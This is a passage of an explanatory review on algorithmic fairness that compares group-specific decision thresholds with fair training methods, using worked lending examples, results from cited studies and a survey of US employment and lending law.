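Weak predictions can turn a small difference in outcomes into a large difference in flags. The best of the four models ranked a patient who dropped out above one who didn't only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A calibrated model that predicts this weakly gives most patients a score near the base rate. The base rate was just above one half, so a slightly higher score could move many patients across a threshold of 0.5.

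Wang and colleagues used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to set group thresholds and compared them with two other corrections. Reweighing gives some training cases more weight, and exponentiated gradient reduction adds a fairness constraint to training. The table shows the remaining gap in false positive rates between black and white patients, in percentage points.

| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
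|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighing | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Group thresholds | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Group thresholds left the smallest gap for three of the four models, but often by increasing errors. The false positive rate usually rose for white patients and fell for black patients, and in some cases it rose for both. A clinic with few outreach workers would then spend more of their time on patients who would have stayed anyway.

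Among patients who would drop out, the models also flagged a larger share of black patients than white patients, by 22 to 25 percentage points. As at the Ontario college, which group is worse off depends on whether a flag leads to useful support or to closer monitoring and suspicion.

### When patients are better off with one threshold

Equal error rates don't necessarily give patients the best care. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) weigh a treatment's expected benefit to the patient against its expected harm. If a necessary treatment does nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, treatment is worthwhile on average for patients whose risk is above 0.1. When scores are calibrated within each group, and the harms and benefits are the same for everyone, that threshold is best for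 every group. Lowering it for one group would mean treating people who can expect more harm than benefit.

Pfohl and colleagues apply this to statins, which doctors prescribe partly based on a patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Common risk estimates are too high for some groups and too low for others, which gives a hospital a good reason to use separate thresholds. If patients in one group who score 0.06 really have a risk of 0.1, a threshold of 0.06 for that group means that both groups start treatment at the same risk. The thresholds would compensate for the inaccurate scores, but error rates could still differ between the groups.

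The argument assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate for every group and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. The second assumption probably holds for statins but often fails for nurses' phone calls and hospital beds.

### When the number of places is fixed

A tuberculosis screening programme in Manila set its threshold according to how many people it could test. The programme used software to score people and referred those above the threshold for a laboratory test. According to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026), a threshold of 25 sent 37.5% of people for testing, but the programme could handle at most 35%. Staff raised the threshold to 28 after calculating that this would have sent 29 of the 88 people screened, or about 33%. Over the following months, referrals stayed between 32% and 34%.

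The programme did not compare groups. Lowering the threshold for one group would have meant raising it for others to stay within the programme's limit.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, build such a limit into the choice of threshold. They use one threshold for everyone because they regard group thresholds as unlawful in some fields. For each possible threshold, they calculate

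α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × gap in true positive rates

The weights α, β and γ represent how much the institution cares about each problem. The institution finds the threshold with the lowest total and the lowest threshold that keeps the number of people flagged within capacity, then uses the higher of the two.

In tests on income, reoffending and diabetes data, capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. That share depends on the weights. In a separate test with room to flag 25% of people, capacity determined the threshold in 32% of cases when α was 0.5 and in all cases when α was 3 or more. An institution that gives a high weight to missed cases will want to flag more people than it can help, so its capacity sets the threshold.

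A single threshold gave little control over the gap. On the COMPAS data, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 reduced the gap in true positive rates from 19.5 points to 16.4, but the share of reoffenders flagged fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Raising capacity from 10% to 30% improved both measures. Averaged over all three datasets, the share of true cases flagged roughly doubled, from 25.5% to 52.5%, and the gap fell from 14.2 points to 11.9.

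Singh and colleagues also report that standard fairness criteria become almost useless when there is a tight limit on how many people can be flagged. With room to flag 25% of people, their equalised odds rule flagged no more true cases than random selection would. Their demographic parity rule left most of the places empty, flagging only 8% of people in the COMPAS data and less than 1% in the diabetes data. Both rules were simple heuristics, and better ones exist.

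The example lender shows what a better rule can do. Suppose it can make only 600 loans, or 30% of the 2,000 applications:

| Rule | Loans to A / B | Repayers who get a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 400 / 200 | 540 |
| Equal approval rates | 300 / 300 | 520 |
| Equal true positive rates | 318 / 282 | 524 |
| Random selection | 300 / 300 | 370 |

The lender fills its places in each group from the highest score down. It loses at most 20 good borrowers by meeting either fairness criterion. A fixed number of places makes the trade-off between groups explicit, but the scores are still useful, since both rules do far better than chance.

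In a 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave an early estimate of that trade-off for Broward County, Florida. They assumed the county would detain 30% of defendants before trial, and compared the rule that detains those most likely to commit a violent crime with rules that also meet a fairness criterion.

| Criterion | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
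|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar criminal histories | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means that the rule without a fairness criterion would have released the person. Because the number of detention places was fixed, detaining fewer high-risk black defendants meant detaining more low-risk white ones. These estimates come from historical records, not from a court that changed its policy. They also depend on records of offences, which can miss crimes and reflect where the police look.

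### One method in eight settings

Narla applies the same tool, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations, the widest test of group thresholds so far. Two use law school data, and the others cover criminal justice, income, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and education. The table shows the percentage-point gap in positive prediction rates between the highest and lowest groups, before and after the tool was used to target demographic parity.

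| Evaluation | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Income (US census) | Race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Law school, race in the model | Race | 32.9 → 1.1 | Not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Law school, race left out | Race | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| Student performance | Sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
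| Medical expenditure | Race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Lending Club | Income band | 1.8 → 1.9 | Not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Farm loans | Business type | 0.5 → 1.6 | Not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 |

The gap began above 20 points in 14 cases and shrank in nine of them. If the law school data is counted only once, it shrank in six of 11 or seven of 12, depending on which version is kept. The gap began below 5 points in four cases and grew in three of them.

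Five large gaps grew, and very small groups explain the four in the COMPAS and income data. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The positive rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so that one person could set one end of the gap. The published COMPAS gaps of 85.7, 71.4 and 57.1 points match six-sevenths, five-sevenths and four-sevenths, which suggests that changing the prediction for one Asian defendant was enough to move the gap by 14 points.

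Narla measured the gaps again without groups that had fewer than 30 people in the test set. This removed eight of 1,235 people from the COMPAS results and 30 of 20,000 from the income results. All six gaps now shrank:

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 38.5 → 18.7 | 20.2 → 16.3 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Income | 30.1 → 11.4 | 27.6 → 17.7 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

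With this change, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank, but only one of the six in this table ended below 10 points, the level that Narla treats as broadly acceptable. Leaving out the smallest groups stops a handful of people from determining the result for everyone else, but it doesn't show whether the model treats members of those groups fairly.

The fifth exception was the random forest for student performance. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the models, and the random forest had fitted those records perfectly. When Narla instead chose the thresholds on a quarter of the training records held back from training, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3. The same change reversed the random forest's failure on the medical expenditure data, where the gap fell from 8.6 points to 3.7.

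The other models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, improved less in all four comparisons when the thresholds were set on held-out data, perhaps because this left fewer records both for training the models and for setting the thresholds. The student figures are also rough because the dataset has only 395 students. If a fifth of them formed the test set, as with COMPAS, the standard error of a gap between women and men could be about 11 points.

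### The Lending Club result

ThresholdOptimizer achieved near-perfect parity on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, but in a way that few lenders would accept. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, although the lowest quarter defaulted only 1.4 times as often. After the correction, the ratio of predicted default rates was 0.97.

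The model had gone from flagging fewer than 4% of all borrowers to flagging about 40% in every income band, rather than becoming more lenient towards people with low incomes. Only 20% defaulted, so even if the model flagged every defaulter, at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid.

Much of this probably came from changing the objective. The original model used the standard threshold of 0.5, which few borrowers reach when only 20% default. Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which for accurate scores puts the threshold near the base rate of 0.2. A lender that made the same change without a fairness criterion would also flag many more people. Narla acknowledges that the comparison changed the objective and added the fairness criterion at the same time, and that the study had no unconstrained model with the same objective.

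The same problem weakens the finding that the method harms models that are already fair. On the farm loans, the share of businesses flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% defaulted. When a lender flags only 2% of businesses, the gap between two types can hardly be large in percentage points. Measured by ratio, the gradient boosting model became fairer, going from flagging partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations to 1.04 times as often. But the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, so the case counts as a failure.

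The third failure in a case that was already nearly fair, on Lending Club, was an increase of a tenth of a point. A lender with a small gap has little to gain from correcting it, but these three cases are weak evidence that a correction would do harm.

### When group thresholds are likely to work

A large initial gap between groups is the best sign that group thresholds will help, provided the gap is not due to sampling error. Sampling error can easily make a 2-point gap look like a 3-point one, but it is unlikely to hide an improvement from 30 points to 3. As a rough guide, Narla suggests that the method tends to succeed when the gap is around 20 points and may backfire when it is around 5. A hospital would do better to compare its gap with the margin of error for its own groups.

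Each group also needs enough people for its threshold to work on new cases. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022), researchers chose separate thresholds for groups of patients when predicting deaths in hospital. The thresholds made little difference for large groups, such as middle-aged patients, but predictions got worse for small ones, such as patients under 30, probably because the thresholds fitted chance patterns in the small samples. Narla's minimum of 30 people rules out only the least reliable thresholds, because a rate of 50% measured on 30 people still has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

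How well group thresholds work also depends on the quality of the scores. In the opioid study, group thresholds left a gap of almost 20 points for the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that its scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a threshold to separate patients well. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hardt and colleagues showed that randomising some decisions can equalise error rates even when a model gives only a yes or no. Still, such extreme scores were unjustified, because the model ranked patients correctly only about two-thirds of the time. A clinic could recalibrate such scores before choosing thresholds, then check the result on patients whose data were not used in either step.

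That check needs fresh data, and a clinic has to repeat it as its patients change. Kozodoi and colleagues found that equalised odds widened the gap on new applicants in three of seven credit datasets. In Narla's study, the gap in positive predictions never fell below 10 points for nine of the 21 corrected models, though some would have passed as improvements. Narla also tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds 10 points over time and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. The monitor flagged those nine models almost immediately. When Narla simulated a gradual return towards the original gaps, the monitor flagged five more within eight steps. It raised no alarm for the other seven, including one whose gap rose from 1 point to about 13 shortly before the simulation ended.

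## Is adjusting scores afterwards worse than training a fair model?

Adjusting scores afterwards can be much worse than training a fair model if the scores have lost information needed for a fair decision. If the scores are close to the true probabilities and the institution may use the group label, no fair model can do much better than well-chosen group thresholds. In most direct comparisons, adjusted models have matched or beaten models trained to be fair. Some credit studies found the opposite, but differences in study design could account for much of the disagreement.

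### An example where adjustment fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which adjusting the most accurate model gives a far worse result than training with fairness in mind. A second imaginary lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, C and D. In C, 90% of applicants repay, and in D, 10% do. The lender also knows whether each applicant has a good payment record. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have one.

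| Group | Payment record | Applicants | Repayers | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Good | 740 | 720 | 97.3% |
| C | Bad | 260 | 180 | 69.2% |
| D | Good | 260 | 80 | 30.8% |
| D | Bad | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |

This lender would make the fewest mistakes by approving everyone in C and no one in D, since even the applicants in C with a bad record will probably repay. That rule is right 90% of the time, but it approves all the applicants who would repay in C and none of those in D.

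Suppose the lender tries to correct this afterwards with only the model's yes-or-no recommendations. The model recommends everyone in C and no one in D, so its output contains no information beyond the applicant's group. The lender can satisfy equalised odds only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, and those decisions would be right half the time. Approving everyone with a good payment record would also satisfy equalised odds but would be right 80% of the time.

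In the general version, the group label predicts repayment incorrectly with probability ε and the payment record does so with probability 2ε, for any ε below a quarter. As ε shrinks, the fair rule's error rate approaches zero, while the adjusted model is still wrong half the time.

The failure comes from the training objective. A model trained only to minimise mistakes needs to learn whether each person's probability is above or below one half, and can discard everything else. If the model had output the four probabilities in the table, the lender could have set a threshold of 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D. Those thresholds approve exactly the applicants with a good record, so the adjusted model would have been as good as the best fair one.

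A second example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that adjusting afterwards can fail even when the lender has a score. Suppose the lender uses only models that rely on one piece of information. Group is the best single predictor, so the trained model gives everyone in C a score of 0.9 and everyone in D a score of 0.1. Again the lender can't tell applicants in the same group apart, and no adjustment can recover the payment records that the model ignored. A lender that imposed the fairness criterion during training would have chosen the payment record as the predictor instead.

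Every real model is restricted in some way, because nobody has unlimited data. But the example also needs group to predict the outcome better than anything else the model could use, which is a hard condition to meet. For the lender with groups A and B, predicting from group alone is 61.75% accurate, the same as approving everyone, while predicting from the scores is 72.25% accurate.

Woodworth and colleagues propose keeping post-processing as a second step, training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data and then correcting the result on the other half. If neither error rate differs by more than α between groups after training, the correction adds at most α to the share of wrong decisions. It also makes the fairness guarantee more reliable, because training alone can leave a larger gap on new cases when the model is complex.

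Training the best fair model can also be impractical. Woodworth and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal linear model whose yes-or-no decisions satisfy equalised odds. In-processing methods use approximations, so an institution can't assume they will find the model that beats post-processing in theory.

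### When good scores are enough

The main argument for post-processing is the proof by Hardt and colleagues that when scores are the true probabilities, no fair rule can outperform the best fair rule based on score and group alone. For imperfect scores, they bound the extra loss at 2√2·d, where d measures how far the scores are from the true probabilities.

The bound guarantees nothing for the lender with the one-feature model. At a threshold of 0.95, the ideal scores place 80% of C's repayers above the threshold and the real scores place none there. So d is 0.8 and the bound is about 2.26, but the share of wrong decisions can never exceed 1.

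Even calibrated scores can be too uninformative to yield a useful fair rule. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) proves that if scores are calibrated within groups, its adjustment finds the best fair rule derivable from them. The one-feature scores are calibrated, since 90% of C and 10% of D repay, but the best fair rule derivable from them is no better than a coin toss. An institution therefore also needs to check how well the scores separate good and bad outcomes within each group.

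*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) later proved that the adjusted rule is consistent, meaning that if the original scores approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, the rule's error approaches that of the best fair rule. The paper also extended the theory of group thresholds to scores with ties, where the best rule may have to decide at random for people exactly at the threshold.

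Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, give a version for demographic parity. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ best fair error + 2e + 2γ + 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3) + 4√((2K + 2 ln(2/δ))/N)

Here e is the average distance between the score and the true probability, N is the number of fresh cases used to choose the rule, and K is the number of groups. Near each threshold, the rule decides randomly within a band of width γ, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. As N grows, the last three terms vanish if γ shrinks slowly enough that γ·N^(1/3) keeps growing. This leaves only 2e, which is zero when the scores equal the true probabilities.

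This bound converges very slowly. With two groups, a million cases, 95% confidence and the best choice of γ, the last three terms still add up to about 97 percentage points. The theorem supports the approach in principle, but a lender can't use it to predict how much accuracy they will lose.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic argue that their result doesn't contradict Woodworth and colleagues, whose adjustment had access only to yes-or-no predictions. Their argument covers the first example but not the second, in which the model gives a score. The consistency theorem doesn't apply to the second example because it assumes that the scores approach the true probabilities, which a one-feature model's scores never will if other features matter.

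For one weaker criterion, adjusting a restricted model afterwards can work as well as training a fair one. Woodworth and colleagues call this criterion equalised correlations, and it limits the linear relationship between score and group to what the outcome explains. If the institution uses linear models and squared error, it can adjust the best unconstrained model to get the best one that meets the criterion. The adjustment requires only the averages, variances and correlations of the score, group and outcome.

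### Comparing methods on equal terms

These theorems leave open whether ordinary models produce good enough scores. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to find out. Hardt also co-wrote the paper that introduced the threshold method. The data came from a survey of medical expenditure and from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which supplied five prediction tasks, such as predicting income and employment. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records, and the protected attribute was race.

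Cruz and Hardt compared four ordinary types of model with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. Combining the fairness methods with compatible models gave 20 algorithms, and they trained each with 50 settings. They repeated this in 11 evaluations, using each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, and the medical survey once.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two problems with earlier comparisons. First, researchers usually required post-processing to completely close the gap in error rates between groups, while competing methods only narrowed it. Second, the competing methods often used different underlying models, so a method could look better because its model predicted better.

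To deal with the first problem, Cruz and Hardt let post-processing leave a gap in error rates between groups. Each group gets its own pair of error rates, on or below its ROC curve, and neither rate may differ by more than a chosen amount r between any two groups. A linear program finds the most accurate solution.

Tolerating a small gap between groups can noticeably reduce the loss of accuracy. Full equalised odds lowers the example lender's accuracy from 72.25% to 71.2%. If the lender accepts a gap of 5 points, it can leave A's decisions unchanged and approve about 119 of the 200 applicants in B who score 0.45. Its accuracy is then 71.7%, so it loses a little over half as much.

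For the second problem, they introduced unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring the fairness criterion. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

Suppose the example lender's competitor uses the same applicants to train a model that satisfies equalised odds with 70.5% accuracy. The example lender's ordinary model has 72.25% accuracy but a gap of 19.8 points, so neither model is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the competitor's accuracy only to 71.5%, the example lender has the better scores. Adjusting those scores to satisfy equalised odds gives 71.2% accuracy, compared with the competitor's 70.5% at the same level of fairness.

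In each evaluation, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for every tolerance from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of one percentage point. On new data, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

Still, on three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt say this may be because these methods use more computing time. Two of the in-processing methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model, whereas choosing the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

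Some of the evaluations were also weak tests. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two, so there was little to correct. The results on the medical survey had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds, and only on data in tables. Their results don't rule out cases like those Woodworth and colleagues describe in other settings.

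### Other comparisons with in-processing

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic had earlier compared methods on the same types of model, aiming for demographic parity between women and men. They used the Adult income data and 30,000 records of credit card customers. Their own method sets a threshold for each group and makes random decisions within a band of scores near it. The in-processing method was exponentiated gradient reduction, which retrains a model repeatedly under a fairness constraint. The table shows accuracy on new cases.

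| Data | Model | No fairness method | Alabdulmohsin and Lucic | In-processing | Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Random forest | 85.7% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| Adult | Nearest neighbours | 86.8% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Adult | Neural network | 85.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 84.9% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| Credit cards | Random forest | 81.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
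| Credit cards | Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| Credit cards | Neural network | 80.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| Credit cards | Logistic regression | 80.6% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 78.3% |

All three fairness methods reduced the gap in positive predictions to 2 points or less. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's method was at least as accurate as in-processing in seven of the eight cases. Accuracy could rise on the credit card data because Alabdulmohsin and Lucic deliberately biased the training records but not the test records.

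Reject option classification sometimes failed in the same study. On photographs of celebrities, it left gaps of up to 15 points for neural networks whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. Without random decisions, it could not treat people with nearly identical scores differently.

More recent work mostly supports treating accurate prediction and fairness as separate steps. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies in-processing techniques to the predictions of a finished model. The adjusted models performed almost exactly as well as models trained with the same techniques from the start. The adjuster needed only the original predictions and the fairness constraint, not access to the original training process.

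Pre-processing can also lead to the same decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that the most accurate rule for suitably altered data is the best fair rule for the original data. The result holds for ideal models, so it doesn't show which method works best with limited data.

Combining in-processing with post-processing has brought little benefit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trains models under a fairness constraint until the gap falls below a set level, then adjusts their outputs. On data about exam results and income, the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. This is disappointing for the two-step approach of Woodworth and colleagues, though the test used a different procedure and involved more than two possible outcomes.

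### Adjusting without the group label

Group thresholds have an advantage over many fair models because they use the group label at decision time. Bias scores can be compared more closely with those models because they need only an estimate of each person's group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) explains theoretically why an estimate can work. Without the label, the best fair rule shifts each person's threshold according to their probability of belonging to each group.

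Chen and colleagues compared bias scores with a 2017 in-processing method by Zafar and others, which limits the relationship between group and the model's output during training. On the Adult dataset, bias scores gave higher accuracy at similar gaps in both demographic parity and equalised odds.

They also beat the in-processing method on COMPAS, but accuracy fell sharply and the gaps on new cases often exceeded their targets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size (5,278 cases). For demographic parity on COMPAS, a post-processing method that used the group label did better.

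The third dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Models predicted whether a person had been labelled attractive, had a big nose or had bags under their eyes. The in-processing method, designed for images of faces, came from a 2022 paper by Park and others. Each cell gives accuracy, then the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Prediction, groups | No fairness method | In-processing | Bias scores, 10-point target | Bias scores, 5-point target | Bias scores, 1-point target |
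|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 81.9% / 23.8 | 79.1% / 6.5 | 80.9% / 6.7 | 80.1% / 2.2 | 79.3% / 4.0 |
| Attractive, age | 82.0% / 24.7 | 79.1% / 12.4 | 79.7% / 10.9 | 78.2% / 6.6 | 76.9% / 2.0 |
| Big nose, sex | 84.1% / 44.9 | 82.9% / 5.0 | 83.5% / 8.4 | 83.3% / 4.3 | 83.2% / 1.7 |
| Big nose, age | 84.5% / 21.0 | 84.1% / 4.8 | 84.3% / 10.6 | 84.2% / 4.1 | 83.6% / 2.4 |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 85.2% / 19.0 | 83.4% / 3.0 | 85.0% / 8.2 | 84.7% / 5.6 | 83.1% / 1.7 |
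| Bags under eyes, age | 85.6% / 13.7 | 83.5% / 1.6 | 85.1% / 9.5 | 85.1% / 5.4 | 83.6% / 1.8 |

In the first four rows, at least one setting of the bias scores was more accurate and fairer than in-processing. In the last two, the institution would have to choose between slightly higher accuracy and a slightly smaller gap. With the bias scores, it can also choose among several trade-offs without retraining the model.

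The method of Hardt and colleagues was 2 to 8 points less accurate than bias scores with a 1-point target, even though it could use the group label. In the comparison by Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, it was up to 4 points less accurate than in-processing.

Theory gives no reason for group thresholds on good scores to lose by so much. The gap may be so large because the researchers gave the method yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The example lender reaches 71.2% accuracy under equalised odds when it adjusts scores, but only 68.7% when it adjusts yes-or-no recommendations. Anyone comparing methods should check whether the software receives scores or yes-or-no predictions.

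### Why in-processing looked cheaper in credit

In the credit study by Kozodoi and colleagues, in-processing reduced profit by 4% to 14% on average, compared with 27% to 60% for post-processing. This ranking doesn't hold in every credit study, as Moldovan's results show.

One likely reason is that the base models differed. The post-processing results were averaged over four ordinary models, whereas a lender would adjust only its best model, as Cruz and Hardt did. They tested this explanation on census and health data, and the apparent advantage of other methods disappeared when post-processing started from the best scores.

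In the credit study, the in-processing methods could keep a large gap between groups if that was more profitable, while equalised odds had to aim for no gap. Cruz and Hardt also tested partial parity, and in their census results post-processing did as well as the other methods when it was allowed to leave the same gap.

The closest test of these two explanations on credit data is Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's comparison, which used credit card records. In-processing had no advantage when both approaches used the same types of model and had to meet the same level of fairness. But the comparison included only one in-processing method, used sex as the protected attribute, and measured accuracy.

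None of these comparisons tests whether in-processing has an advantage when the aim is profit. The theory of Hardt and colleagues allows different mistakes to have different costs, as long as the institution chooses its thresholds for those costs. If a default costs the example lender six times what a repaid loan earns, the most profitable equalised odds rule earns 73, while the most accurate one loses about 1,700. A lender that runs standard software set to maximise accuracy could therefore blame fairness for a loss caused by maximising accuracy instead of profit.

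The proof that score and group are enough relies on swapping people who share both, which leaves error rates unchanged. But if one of them wants to borrow ten times as much as the other, the swap changes the lender's profit. A method that also uses the loan amount could then do better than group thresholds, whether it acts during training or afterwards.

Use of the group label is a less convincing explanation for the credit results. The label gives post-processing more information and should reduce the performance lost to fairness, as Hou and Zhang show for equal opportunity. The label matters more when the lender isn't allowed to use it, because group thresholds are then unavailable. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that post-processing can still compete in that case, but they didn't test it on loans.

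Sample size may also matter. Cruz and Hardt chose thresholds on at least 100,000 people in each census task, while Kozodoi and colleagues had about 120 for the German credit data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to unprocess the credit models, adjust the best scores to match each competitor's gap, and measure profit on new applicants, which none of the studies here has done.

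## Is it lawful and fair to hold groups to different thresholds?

In the United States, employers may not use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, and lenders may not use race or sex as a variable in a credit score. These rules leave very little room for group thresholds on those characteristics. EU law lets some institutions use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but it gives no general permission to treat people differently by group afterwards. The moral question is less settled than the legal one, and the answer depends partly on whether a correction helps anyone.

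### An employment test scored by group

In the 1980s, the US government promoted a practice that critics called race-norming, which is very close to using group thresholds. State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test of abilities such as reasoning and dexterity, to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than other applicants. From 1981, the Department of Labor encouraged the offices to convert each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other) and to refer people in order of percentile.

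Converting scores within groups has the same effect as setting a threshold for each group. If the example lender ranked applicants within their own group and approved the top 60% of each, it would approve everyone in A who scored at least 0.7 and everyone in B who scored at least 0.55. An applicant in A with a score of 0.55 would be refused a loan that an applicant in B with the same score would get, even though the lender could describe the rule as one percentile cut-off for everyone.

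The Department of Justice objected in 1986 that the practice discriminated against applicants outside the two minority groups. A committee of the National Research Council then reviewed the test and, in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), defended adjusting the scores. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so it screened out a larger share of capable workers in the lower-scoring groups. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion, published 27 years later, addresses the same problem.

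Congress rejected the committee's solution. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Singh and colleagues cite it as a reason to use a single threshold. The section's wording appears to cover reject option classification as well as group thresholds, because both change a person's result according to group. It doesn't mention age or disability. It also applies only to "employment related tests", so it would cover a model that ranks CVs only if a court regards the model as such a test.

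Public bodies and organisations that take federal money face further limits on the use of race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. A public hospital that set thresholds by race, as the New York team did for its asthma model, could face a similar challenge. Thresholds by type of insurance, which the team used for readmissions, carry less legal risk.

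### What US lending law forbids

Lending has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. It originally prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. The example lender's single threshold of 0.5 is neutral, but it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so it could raise a disparate impact question. Separate thresholds would close the gap, but using them would be disparate treatment.

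According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a statistically sound scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender that set a lower threshold for women would be using sex to decide who gets credit, even if the model behind the score had never used it. Singh and colleagues, who are engineers, say flatly that group thresholds are illegal in credit, and the text of the rules supports that claim for race and sex.

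The rule is less simple for age. Several of the credit studies described earlier lowered the threshold for people under 25. A US lender that did so would probably still break the rule, because elderly applicants would face a stricter threshold than young ones.

Outside mortgage lending, lenders also lack the group labels these methods need, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race or sex. A lender may collect such data for a self-test, an internal check for discrimination, but may not consider it when judging an applicant's creditworthiness, which is when threshold adjustment requires it.

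Lenders therefore usually test for racial gaps using estimates of race. The common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, found that a CFPB white paper on the method had encouraged many firms to use it. The white paper also gave firms a reason not to ask borrowers their race directly. Even if the law allowed group thresholds, estimated labels would make them less effective. When 20% of the example lender's labels were wrong both in the sample and at decision time, equalising true positive rates removed only about half of the gap.

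The data available to outsiders is also shrinking. A second CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, reduced what lenders must report about small business loans. The removed items include prices, reasons for refusal and detailed racial categories, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

### The four-fifths rule

Software for measuring fairness often flags a gap when one group's approval rate is less than 80% of another's. This four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The agencies treated it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. It isn't part of ECOA or Regulation B, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a lender complies with lending law.

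The example lender fails the test at a threshold of 0.5, because its approval rates of 60% and 80% give a ratio of 0.75. If it lowered the threshold to 0.4 for everyone, it would approve 90% of A and 80% of B, a ratio of 0.89, and would pass without using anyone's group membership. However, accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, and the lender would approve many more people who default.

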